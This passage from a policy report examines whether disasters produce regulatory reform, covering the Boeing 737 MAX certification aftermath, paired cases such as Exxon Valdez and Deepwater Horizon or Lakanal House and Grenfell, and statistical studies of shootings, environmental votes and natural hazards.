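A manufacturer changing an existing model must now support its assumptions about pilots' reaction times with tests or other technical evidence. Since late 2021 the FAA has also included airline pilots with varied experience in the evaluations that determine what training pilots need. This is a sensible response to the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, but it depends on the tests being run honestly. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was recertifying the MAX in 2020.

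Progress has been slower on estimating risk after an accident. According to AVweb's account of the inspector general's review, the FAA's guidance was a decade old, and it still lacked good numerical data on how pilots behave. The National Academy of Sciences made 13 recommendations about the method behind the December 2018 estimate, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

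In two incidents in 2023, smoke from a damaged engine entered a MAX. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the FAA followed its policy but that pilots remained "vulnerable" without better guidance. As in 2018, Boeing kept adding aircraft that would later need a permanent fix.

#### Pressure from employers

In a 2016 survey of Boeing's ODA unit, almost 40% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The act made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with the unit's work. In September 2022 the FAA required companies to investigate every complaint of interference and report the result, and it let unit members contact FAA officials directly.

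The policy has worked less well in practice. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA had not made Boeing describe complaints in enough detail. Some FAA managers had started a request to expand the Boeing unit's powers without knowing that investigations into undue pressure were under way.

### The waiver for the MAX 7 and MAX 10

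One part of the act would have forced Boeing to redesign the cockpit. From 27 December 2022, the FAA could not certify an airliner unless its warning system ranked alerts by urgency and helped the crew decide what to do first. The 737's older system did not meet this standard, and the FAA had not yet certified the small MAX 7 or the large MAX 10.

Boeing's chief executive said in 2022 that the company might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress kept the deadline. Boeing argued that pilots who moved between versions of the MAX would be less safe with two different warning systems. Relatives of the crash victims opposed a waiver. That December, Congress exempted both aircraft through a large spending law. In return, it required the whole MAX fleet to have an extra check on the angle readings and a way to silence false stall warnings.

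Boeing's argument about mixed fleets had merit, but the same aim of keeping the MAX similar to older 737s had led the company to play down MCAS and resist extra pilot training. The waiver came two years after the act, before the requirement had applied to any new model. The waiver is a clear case of rollback, although the two improvements softened it.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Workers had removed the panel for a repair at Boeing's factory and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place.

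The FAA responded much faster than it had after Lion Air. It grounded 171 aircraft within a day and announced later that month that it would not let Boeing increase MAX production (FAA, 2024). A six-week audit then found multiple failures to meet quality standards at Boeing and its main supplier (Associated Press, *Boeing audit turns up ‘multiple instances’ of ‘non-compliance issues,’ FAA says*, 2024). Boeing also withdrew a request to certify the MAX 7 without first fixing an engine anti-ice system that could overheat. So a near miss can bring quick action, at least when the danger is easy to see and the same company has recently had two fatal crashes. But the action was aimed at one company's factories and did not change the general law on certification.

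The 2020 act had done little about production. It created fines for aircraft that didn't match their approved design, but most of its provisions concerned how the FAA approves designs. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when the required minimum was 54. Inspectors largely chose for themselves what to check, and they usually worked the weekday first shift, so they missed tasks that Boeing did at other times. They recorded a process in their database only if they found something wrong with it, which made it hard to tell which processes nobody had checked.

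The Alaska Airlines case also shows how little the final approval of an aircraft can achieve. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in November 2019, so the agency itself was responsible for approving this aircraft. By the time of that approval, an interior wall covered the place where the bolts were missing.

### What Boeing got back in 2026

The inspector general criticised the FAA in 2024 for having no criteria for when to return this authority to Boeing. From September 2025 the agency ran a trial in which its inspectors and Boeing's staff issued the certificates in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported similar production quality under both arrangements, based on eight months of data, and it returned the authority for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

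The comparison is better than no test, but Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching, and the announcement gave no figures. Similar results could also mean that both groups missed the same faults. Still, the decision probably does little harm to safety. The FAA hadn't caught the missing bolts when it signed the certificate, and inspectors who no longer have to issue certificates can spend more time on earlier stages of production.

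Two weeks later the FAA (2026) certified the design of the MAX 7 after almost a decade of review. The agency did or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, failure analyses, crew alerts and assumptions about pilots. It also required changes to the flight-control software, the alerting system and the engine anti-ice system, so the cockpit still changed despite the waiver, although Boeing avoided replacing the whole warning system.

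### Whether delegation really changed

Since the crashes, the FAA has continued to delegate certification work to Boeing's employees, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. Critics think the FAA's supervision is too weak. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) criticised the agency's "reactive regulatory posture". After the inspector general's 2024 report, Senator Tammy Duckworth argued that the FAA was still not holding Boeing accountable.

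Defenders of delegation reply that it was not the underlying problem. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was effective and should continue, with more independence for the company units. Defenders think the important change is that the FAA now checks who does the work and decides the most safety-critical questions itself.

The defenders have the better case on design certification. In 2016 the FAA delegated the review of MCAS to Boeing without understanding the system, but it examined the equivalent systems on the MAX 7 directly. The evidence on production up to 2024 favours the critics, and the FAA's own account of the 2026 trial is not enough to outweigh it.

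The FAA could not realistically have ended delegation, because it had too few engineers to take the work back. The act authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep specialists, about a tenth of the certification service's annual budget. That could pay for better supervision, but not for the FAA to do the delegated work itself. Supervision is also easier to weaken than a ban, since it depends on how many people the FAA can hire and how closely they check the work. Congress kept up some of the pressure in its 2024 law renewing the FAA's powers, which extended several provisions of the act and required yearly training for ODA unit members, according to FAA testimony.

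### The five questions

1. Did the rules change, and was it a repair or a redesign? They changed mainly by repair. The FAA took back some decisions, which comes close to a redesign for the most safety-critical systems, but company employees still do delegated work and manufacturers can still amend decades-old certificates.

2. How long did it take? The act came 26 months after the Lion Air crash. The rule on analysing failures took almost six years, and manufacturers have until May 2027, more than eight years after the crash, to put their safety management systems fully in place.

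3. Did the change address the cause? It did for MCAS. Boeing rewrote the software before the MAX flew again, and the disclosure rules target the kind of information that the FAA had lacked. Congress did much less about factory quality, which caused the next serious accident.

4. Did it last? Most of it has so far, but Congress waived the cockpit requirement for the two aircraft it would have affected first. Boeing's recovery of its sign-off authority reversed an emergency measure from 2019 and left the act itself unchanged.

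5. How much harm came first? The two crashes killed 346 people. The Lion Air crew that landed safely the evening before the first crash had given a warning at no cost in lives, but it did not stop the next flight, even in an industry known for its near-miss reporting. The first crash was a far more costly warning, and the FAA answered it with a directive to pilots and a plan to change the software later.

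## Paired comparisons: similar disasters with different regulatory results

Relying on the three case histories would mean selecting on the outcome, because people cite them for the reforms that followed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 40 serious disasters led to reform, a rate of 25%. Years later, people remember eight of those 10 disasters but only one of the other 30. Anyone who works from the remembered cases will find that eight of nine, or 89%, led to reform.

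Many disasters seem to change little. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on focusing events and reports that many fail to produce the mobilisation that usually comes with a change in the political agenda. Nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract. Even when a law follows, legislators may have learned little, since many laws only add money to existing programmes. Balleisen and colleagues found that responses to crises range from reorganising government to "cosmetically masking inaction".

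One way to include disasters that didn't lead to reform is to compare each with one in the same field that did. The industry and the lawmaking body are often the same in both cases, which rules out some explanations for the different results. Each disaster without reform is evidence against the claim that a serious disaster is almost always enough to bring reform. But because the pairs are chosen for their different results, they can't show how often reform follows a disaster.

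### Oil spills: Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, a fifth of its cargo. The oil killed thousands of sea otters and birds. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later, after both chambers of Congress passed the final version without a dissenting vote. The act raised penalties for spills, made companies prepare and practise their response, and phased in double hulls, which put a second wall between a tanker's oil and the sea.

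On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's well leaked for 87 days, and a court later found that it had spilled about 134 million gallons, 12 times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled in Alaska. That July the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have tightened drilling rules and removed the limit on a company's liability for damage, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2012 Congress passed a law that mainly sent the fines from the spill to the Gulf states.

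The Interior Department made most of the safety reforms under powers it already had. It broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both collected money from drilling and policed its safety. By October 2011, separate offices did the two jobs. In April 2016, the department issued a stricter rule on blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. It relaxed that rule in 2019 and restored part of it in 2023. Breaking up the agency was a substantial structural change, but a department can reverse its own rules without a vote in Congress.

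*Silver Linings* (Matejova, 2023) attributes much of the reaction to the 1989 spill to its location. Americans thought of Alaska as unspoiled wilderness, and stories about a drunken captain gave them somebody to blame. (A jury later acquitted the captain of operating the ship while drunk.) Matejova gives a similar explanation for the response to a 1969 oil-well blowout off Santa Barbara, California, which polluted the beaches of wealthy, well-connected people. She also records failures that comparisons of these two spills usually leave out. Attempts to pass a federal oil spill law failed in the 1970s despite large tanker spills near Massachusetts and Delaware, so having both a proposal and a spill was not enough to get a law passed.

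Regional politics probably explain the weaker result in 2010 better than the setting does. Louisiana's economy depended on offshore drilling, and politicians from both parties there fought the federal government's temporary ban on deepwater drilling even while the well was leaking. The setting doesn't explain the result very well, because pictures of oil-covered pelicans were in the news for months and BP was an easy target for blame.

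The 1990 act had also made another statute less urgent, because it already required BP to pay for the clean-up and many of the losses. Within two months of the explosion, BP had agreed to a $20 billion compensation fund. The response to the first spill changed the politics of the second, so the two are not independent tests.

### Tower-block fires: Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

On 3 July 2009 a fire in Lakanal House, a 14-storey block in south London, killed six people, three of them children. Panels that contractors had recently fitted below the windows burned through in minutes and let the fire spread to other flats. Emergency operators had told some of the victims to stay where they were.

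The coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to the responsible minister in March 2013. She asked the government to clarify when residents should stay in their flats and to encourage landlords to fit sprinklers in existing towers. She also asked it to rewrite the official guidance on fire safety in building work, particularly on how fire spreads over outside walls. The minister promised a new edition of that guidance by 2016–17, but it had not appeared when Grenfell Tower, in west London, caught fire on 14 June 2017.

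The Grenfell fire killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the 24-storey tower in panels with a plastic core, and the flames climbed from the fourth floor to the top in about 20 minutes. In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new residential buildings more than 18 metres tall.

A larger reform followed in the Building Safety Act of 2022, which created a new regulator for tall residential buildings in England. Builders must get its approval before they start construction and again before people move in. Previously they could choose a private inspector, so the Act changed who decides. The approval system took effect in October 2023, more than six years after the fire.

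The most obvious explanation for the difference is the death toll, which was six at Lakanal House and 72 at Grenfell. Politics inside the government also mattered. After Lakanal House, ministers were trying to reduce regulation and required departments to remove old rules before adding new ones. The public inquiry into Grenfell concluded in 2024 that this agenda so dominated the housing department that officials ignored or delayed even matters affecting people's safety. The policy continued despite the deaths at Lakanal House, but it became very hard to defend after Grenfell.

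An earlier fire suggests that rules can tighten without a high death toll. In June 1999 flames spread up the outside of Garnock Court, a tower block in Irvine, Scotland, and one man died. A committee of the British Parliament recommended that cladding on tall blocks either be non-combustible or pass a full-scale fire test. Scotland tightened its rules in 2005, but England's guidance kept an older, weaker test for cladding panels. The new Scottish Parliament took over building rules a few weeks after the fire, which fits the prediction that redesigns and other large changes come more easily when new people make the decisions.

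### Railways: Chatsworth and East Palestine

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents but can't make rules. Its *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) traces the case for automatic train control to a 1969 collision in Darien, Connecticut, that killed four people. The modern version, positive train control, stops a train if its driver misses a signal or goes too fast. According to the magazine *Trains*, the NTSB later investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented, in which 305 people died.

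On 12 September 2008, a commuter train whose driver had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train. The collision killed 25 people and injured 102, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026). President George W. Bush signed a law 34 days after the collision that required positive train control on lines used by passenger trains and on busy freight lines that carry cargo that is poisonous to inhale.

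Congress could act that quickly because it had almost finished the law before the crash. The House had passed a rail safety bill in October 2007 and the Senate its own version in August 2008. *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* (Peterman, 2008) lists a deadline for positive train control among the bill's main provisions. A similar law might well have passed without Chatsworth, although James Hall, a former NTSB chairman, told *Trains* that it took a "tombstone mentality" to make Congress act.

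Railways had until the end of 2015 to install positive train control. In May of that year an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. Positive train control would have prevented this accident too. Five months later Congress postponed the deadline because railways that weren't ready had said they would have to stop running trains. The new deadline was 2018, with further extensions available, as the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* recounts. Railways met the final deadline at the end of 2020, more than 12 years after Chatsworth, according to the NTSB (2021).

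The East Palestine derailment has not yet produced a law. On 3 February 2023, a wheel bearing overheated on a Norfolk Southern freight train passing through the Ohio town, and 38 cars left the track. Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing* reports that 11 held hazardous materials. Nobody died in the derailment, but to avoid an explosion, crews burned toxic chemicals from five tank cars, sending a dark cloud over the town. The NTSB later called the decision to burn them flawed.

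Members of both parties introduced the Railway Safety Act within weeks. The Office of Congressman Chris Deluzio's *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His 'Railway Safety Act' Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill* (2026) describes the current version. The bill would require detectors for overheating bearings every 15 miles on average, instead of the present 25, and stricter precautions for chemicals like those on the train. It would also increase fines and require at least two crew members on every train.

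The first version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Hurt attributes the long delay to opposition from the railways (*After East Palestine crash, a rail safety win but health questions remain*, 2026). The bill was revived in May 2026 after President Trump backed it while seeking union support for the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). A House committee voted 54 to 11 to add it to a large transport bill, then approved the package 62 to 2.

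The package then stalled. In July the chair of a key Senate committee was leaning against attaching the rail measure to any short-term extension of existing transport law (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language to any highway*). In September Congress passed an extension that runs until 11 December (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*). By 6 November the full House had still not voted on the main bill and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress in January, according to Davis (2026) in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. As of early December 2026, nearly four years after the derailment, the Railway Safety Act is not law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January.

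Regulators have made some changes without Congress. In 2024 one federal agency required two-person crews on most trains, and another required railways to give emergency services up-to-date information about hazardous cargo. Neither rule dealt with overheated bearings.

The absence of immediate deaths probably weakened the pressure for a law, and the bill's contents strengthened the opposition. Unions had wanted a two-person crew requirement for years, but the train at East Palestine had three people aboard. Including the requirement in the bill won the unions' support but gave the railways a reason to fight the whole bill. In an earlier statement provided to Hurt's newspaper, the industry's association said the package contained "extraneous mandates" with no proven safety benefit. That objection has some merit for crew size but much less for the detectors, because a bearing that overheated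 between detectors caused the derailment.

Norfolk Southern says it has spent more than $2 billion on compensation and litigation. It would have owed this money whether or not Congress passed the bill, so it could keep opposing the new requirements without losing any more. The spending therefore did not make deadlock expensive in the sense used in the war-of-attrition model.

### Nuclear treaties: Chernobyl and Fukushima

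A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year. Fallout spread across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected radiation two days later.

Governments adopted two treaties exactly five months after the explosion. One requires countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can request and provide help. Governments negotiated both through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that already included the Soviet Union and its Western rivals. The negotiators started from voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on the same two subjects in 1984 and 1985.

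The treaties addressed the Soviet silence but did nothing to make reactors safer. A binding treaty on reactor safety came only in 1994, and it largely lets each country decide how to meet its general objectives.

After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, more than 150,000 people left their homes, although nobody died of acute radiation sickness. IAEA members endorsed a non-binding action plan that September. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required countries to upgrade existing reactors towards the safety objectives for new ones. Countries including the United States and Russia opposed it, and in February 2015 the treaty's members settled for a non-binding declaration with similar aims.

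The most likely reason for the different results is how much each proposal required of governments. A duty to report accidents places very little burden on a country until it has an accident, while upgrading old reactors is expensive from the start. Most of the fallout from Fukushima also landed in Japan or the Pacific, so other governments had less reason to demand a treaty. Some national regulators, including the NRC in the United States, ordered improvements on their own, which made an international requirement less urgent.

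### Warning shots and international agreements

In AI debates, a warning shot is an event short of the worst catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. A historical study of when warning shots lead to international agreements looked mainly at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19. It concluded that agreements are likelier under five conditions:

- an institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists
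- the cause of the harm is clear
- the harm crosses borders
- governments' political interests are aligned
- a workable solution is available

Three Mile Island did no harm abroad and led to no treaty. The ozone case met all five conditions, but only after years of preparation. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone, and manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. By the time scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations already had a forum for negotiations. DuPont, a leading manufacturer, later supported limits because it expected to profit from substitutes. Countries agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases.

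COVID-19 did far more immediate harm but led to a weaker treaty. Countries disputed how the virus had emerged, and the rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder. Negotiators took more than three years to reach the pandemic agreement of 2025. The United States did not join it, and it gives the World Health Organization no direct enforcement power. The severity of a disaster therefore does not reliably predict the strength of the international response.

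The study uses cases selected for being well documented, clearly bounded, often discussed in AI governance, and varied in how much cooperation followed. Including weak results makes it more informative than a list of successes. But selecting cases that people often discuss still leaves out forgotten disasters, so part of the original problem remains. The five conditions also come from the same cases they explain, and nobody has yet tested them on other cases. According to the study, the conditions overlap and shouldn't be used as a predictive model.

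### Why the pairs cannot rank the causes

Four conditions recur in both the domestic and international cases: a proposal drafted before the event, clear blame, an institution able to carry out the reform, and weakened opposition. The table gives a rough judgement of each, and several entries are debatable.

| Event | Draft ready | Clear blame | Capable institution | Weakened opposition | Main result |
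|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Statute in 17 months |
| *Deepwater Horizon* | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Agency split and new rules, but no comparable statute |
| Lakanal House | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Promised revision of guidance still unfinished after eight years |
| Grenfell Tower | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Ban on combustible walls in 18 months, new approval system in six years |
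| Chatsworth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Statute in five weeks, fully in effect after 12 years |
| East Palestine | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Two agency rules, but no statute after nearly four years |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| Fukushima | No | Partly | Yes | No | Non-binding plan in six months |

Reforms seem to pass faster after a disaster when a draft already exists. The three statutes and treaties that were adopted quickly all had one, while Britain had to design most of its new building safety system after Grenfell. But a proposal can remain unadopted through many accidents, as happened with the oil spill bills of the 1970s and the train control that the NTSB had long campaigned for.

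Weakened opposition matches the results best, since all four events with a "yes" led to a major binding reform and none of the others led to a comparable statute or treaty. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who fills in that column already knows the outcome, and the clearest sign that opponents have weakened is that they lost. A fair test would measure opposition soon after the disaster and before any decision, for example by counting the legislators who had publicly committed to opposing reform.

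The other conditions are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Three of the four successes had all four conditions, so they can't show whether reform would still have followed with one missing. Grenfell suggests that a complete draft and an existing institution aren't always necessary, but its much higher death toll could have made up for their absence.

The conditions also affect each other. Clear blame can weaken an industry's allies, and a capable institution is more likely to have a draft ready. Even if researchers agreed on every entry in the table, eight events would be too few to isolate each condition's effect, especially since the size of the disaster and the cost of the proposed reform also vary. Ranking the conditions would require a much larger set of disasters.

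## Statistical studies of disasters and policy change

Researchers can avoid selecting on the outcome by starting from a list of every event of one kind. They can also estimate how much would have changed anyway by comparing the places a disaster hit with the places it missed. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, is a subtraction:

effect of the disaster = change in the places it hit − change in the places it missed

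In a hypothetical example, states hit by a disaster go from 16 safety bills a year to 20, while other states go from 16 to 18. The estimated effect is two additional bills a year, assuming that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the disaster.

The results depend heavily on whether researchers count news reports and hearings, which reflect attention, or proposals, or enacted rules. A disaster can attract attention without producing many proposals, and legislators can introduce many proposals that never become rules. The claim that crises unlock regulation is about enacted rules, which are the hardest of the three to measure.

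### Mass shootings and state gun laws

American gun laws suit statistical study because they are hard to change, the states write most of them, and there are enough mass shootings to compare. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) studied what state legislatures did in the year after a shooting that killed at least four people, excluding family killings and gang crime. Their data cover 1989 to 2014 and include 20,409 gun bills, of which 3,199 became law.

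A mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills in the state where it occurred, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death increased the number of bills by about 2.3%. The number of gun laws enacted rose by an estimated 9%, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. An average state passed about 2.6 gun laws a year, so a 9% increase is roughly a quarter of a law. On these rough figures, about one in ten of the extra bills became law, compared with about one in six of all gun bills.

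The laws that did pass depended on which party controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +48% | +11% (not significant) |
| Gun laws enacted | +32% | +7% (not significant) |
| Laws that loosened restrictions | +115% | Fewer (not significant) |
| Laws that tightened restrictions | No significant change | No significant change |

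The clearest effect of shootings on enacted law was to loosen it, contrary to what people usually expect. Republican legislatures more than doubled the number of laws they passed that made guns easier to buy or carry. Some Republican legislators argued that armed teachers or bystanders could stop an attacker. Gun-rights supporters were also much better organised during these years, and gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. This fits Birkland's view that who wins after a shock depends partly on who was already organised. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects gun-control campaigners to be better prepared after future shootings, with specific policies ready to promote.

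The one exception in the data is that after shootings that killed ten or more people, legislatures under both parties passed significantly more laws that tightened restrictions. That result comes from only 11 combinations of state and year, so it is fragile. Florida's legislature both tightened and loosened gun laws after the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, which killed 17 people. Within a month it raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21, and the following year it let teachers carry guns.

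The study's main weakness is how it measures whether laws tightened or loosened restrictions. Two people judged this from a summary of each law, but they agreed only 52% of the time. The results on direction therefore use 37% of the laws, and they count a small change the same as a large one. The method also can't detect a national response, because if a shooting in one state leads all fifty to change their laws, the subtraction removes the effect.

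### Whether a shooting changes a legislator's vote

In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2025) scored 14,585 state legislators on their gun bill votes between 2011 and 2022, using ratings of each bill by the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns against gun violence. They then compared legislators' scores before and after a mass shooting in their district with the scores of legislators whose districts had none. The data include 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators.

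The average effect of a shooting on legislators' scores was close to zero. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a shift of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. The effect did not clearly vary with party, distance from the shooting or the features of the shooting.

In interviews, five California legislators whose districts had had a shooting described themselves as more responsive than this, but also reported strong pressure to follow their party. One Republican said the party had warned that each tweet about gun control would add $1 million to the cost of defending the legislator's seat. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the warning, but found that the legislator posted nothing about a gun proposal for 181 days.

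The scores measure legislators' positions relative to each other, so the study would largely miss the effect of a shooting that shifted a whole legislature. Connecticut may be such a case. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, the state passed what the press called the toughest gun law in the country. Both Republicans who represented the area in the state legislature helped pass it. That response was unusual among the shootings in the study, though it is the kind people remember.

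### Congress after five environmental disasters

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, comes closest to testing the effect of industrial accidents. The study asks whether members of the US House of Representatives became more willing to support environmental rules after five disasters:

- the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, New York, in 1978
- Three Mile Island in 1979
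- the gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, which killed more than 2,000 people
- Chernobyl in 1986
- the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989

Kahn used 380 House votes from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, considered important. Fifteen of them came soon after one of the disasters and dealt with the danger it had exposed. The study compares each representative's votes on those 15 with the same person's other environmental votes in the same year.

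On average, representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the post-disaster votes, but the response varied a lot by disaster. Support was 15 points higher than usual on toxic waste votes after Love Canal, but 27 points lower on nuclear power votes after Chernobyl. Liberals became more likely to support the new measures and conservatives less likely. Representatives from the Northeast moved towards stricter rules after Love Canal and Bhopal, while those from the South mostly moved away, except after Love Canal.

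Support also varied with corporate campaign money. A representative who took none was 5.7 percentage points more likely to support a post-disaster measure than other environmental measures. Each additional 10 percentage points of corporate money in a representative's campaign funds lowered that support by 7.5 points, so by these estimates a corporate share of about 8% was enough to cancel the increase. However, Kahn had contribution data for only about half of the representatives.

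Lower support need not mean weaker regulation, because a disaster also changes which measures come to a vote. Suppose a representative will accept rules up to a strictness of 5 on some scale, and most bills are set at 4. After an oil spill, the representative will accept 7, but environmentalists use the opportunity to propose 8. The representative votes no, despite being more willing to regulate than before. If the sponsors then settle for 7, the law will be much stricter than most bills before the spill.

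Kahn found evidence of this. The sponsors of post-disaster measures had taken the pro-environment side in about 73% of their own votes, compared with 57% for sponsors of other environmental measures. Allowing for the sponsor's record reduced the drop in support from 3.3 percentage points to 0.7, which is indistinguishable from zero. (These two figures cover a shorter period, for which sponsors' names were available.)

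Some individual votes also differed considerably from the average. Environmentalists won three of the four votes after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. After Bhopal, the House voted 212 to 211 to create a public register of toxic emissions. That vote lowers the average level of support, but it produced a lasting programme. In a UCLA press release, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress*, Kahn stressed that the disasters had not reduced regulation.

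In 1975 and again in 1987, the House voted on similar measures to make reactor owners pay more of the cost of an accident. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened between the two votes. Among the representatives who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting higher liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way. This is the strongest evidence that politicians did not simply become keener on regulation, although differences in the measures' wording may explain some of the change.

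Counting House votes also leaves out changes made by regulators. In June 1979 the House voted 235 to 147 against a proposal to stop new reactor licences in states without an approved evacuation plan. Fourteen months later the NRC made workable emergency plans a condition of licensing. The study counts this as a defeat for reform, even though the rules became much stricter.

The study's sample is also small and unusual, since 15 votes after five famous disasters can't represent industrial accidents in general. The League of Conservation Voters usually left out nearly unanimous votes, such as the House's final vote of 375 to 5 for its oil spill bill in 1989. Because the study compares votes within a single year, it would miss the effect of a disaster that raised support for all environmental rules at once.

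### Hurricanes and other natural disasters in Congress

Comparing politicians who face the same bills avoids much of the problem with Kahn's method. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* uses federal disaster declarations from 1989 to 2014 and finds that members of Congress became more likely to support stricter environmental regulation in the year after a hurricane hit their districts, and that the change lasted. *Climate Related Natural Disasters and Voting Behaviour* (2022) finds a similar increase in 44 years of data on US senators.

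Although these results seem to contradict Kahn's, in both cases the politicians who acted had the least to lose or were already inclined to act. The response to hurricanes came mainly from experienced members in safe seats, while liberals led the response to the environmental disasters. The members who responded to hurricanes also did worse at the next election. If voters punish politicians for acting after a disaster, public attention is a less dependable source of reform than Kingdon's theory suggests.

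Disasters can even reduce scrutiny of politicians on other matters. According to *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, evening news programmes cut their coverage of politics immediately after a natural disaster, and at the same time members of Congress voted more often with the special interests that had given them money. A disaster may therefore help reformers in one field while making it easier for an industry in another to weaken the rules that govern it.

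### Natural hazards in 85 countries

The broadest test, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), compares countries to see whether those with more frequent or more severe natural disasters did more to prepare for the next one. It uses an international database of disasters, from which it takes 10,976 events between 1970 and 2011, including floods, storms, earthquakes and epidemics. Its policy data come from reports made under a United Nations plan, in which governments scored their own progress on 22 activities from 1 to 5.

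For each of the 85 countries, the study compares disasters in 2007–2011 with the country's long-term average. It then measures the change in the country's policy score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. Deaths, economic losses, the number of people affected and the number of events had little or no relationship with progress. Harder-hit countries had a slight tendency to report less progress.

Countries with similar disaster experiences often differed in how much their policies changed. Economic losses were more than five times the usual level in Chile and more than three times in Japan, which suffered the earthquake and tsunami of 2011. Chile's average score for natural-disaster policy rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest increase of any country, while Japan's did not change. But Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, a reform that the score is unlikely to reflect.

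The scores are the study's main weakness, because officials in each country graded their own government. The United Nations attached no rewards or penalties to them, which removes one reason to exaggerate. But after a bad flood, officials may realize how poor their plans were, so they might lower the score while improving the policy. Nohrstedt and colleagues checked the scores against published research for only two countries, Chile and Swaziland. The California legislators' descriptions of themselves are another reason to be cautious about officials' accounts of their own responses.

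The disasters also happened in the same years that supplied each country's starting score. If a government reformed quickly after a disaster in 2008, its starting score could already be higher, and the study would then record less improvement. Averaging disasters over five years also obscures the effects of single shocks, which are the subject of the theory of focusing events.

### What 549 cities did after disasters

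A later study, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), looked at local measures instead of national scores. It combined data on 673 disasters and 3,604 measures, from flood defences to early-warning systems, that cities reported taking in 2018 and 2019. Nearly half of the measures dealt with a type of disaster that had struck the region in the previous five years.

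The number and severity of disasters had a limited effect on policy overall, and deaths had almost none. Economic losses led to more measures against the same type of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics and officials chosen on merit. This partly fits the war-of-attrition model, in which losses matter when they fall on people who can block a decision. However, richer countries have both more property to lose and better governments, and the study can't fully separate the effects of the two.

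Cities that had suffered more disasters also took fewer measures against other kinds of hazard. Counting reforms would not reveal this drawback of learning from accidents, because a city can respond energetically to its last flood while neglecting to prepare for a heatwave, which it has not yet experienced. Older disasters had no detectable effect.

Cities in the study chose whether to report, and more than half of the measures came from high-income countries. The study also gives a new map and a sea wall the same weight. Its results show what cities say they did, which may differ from what the law required.

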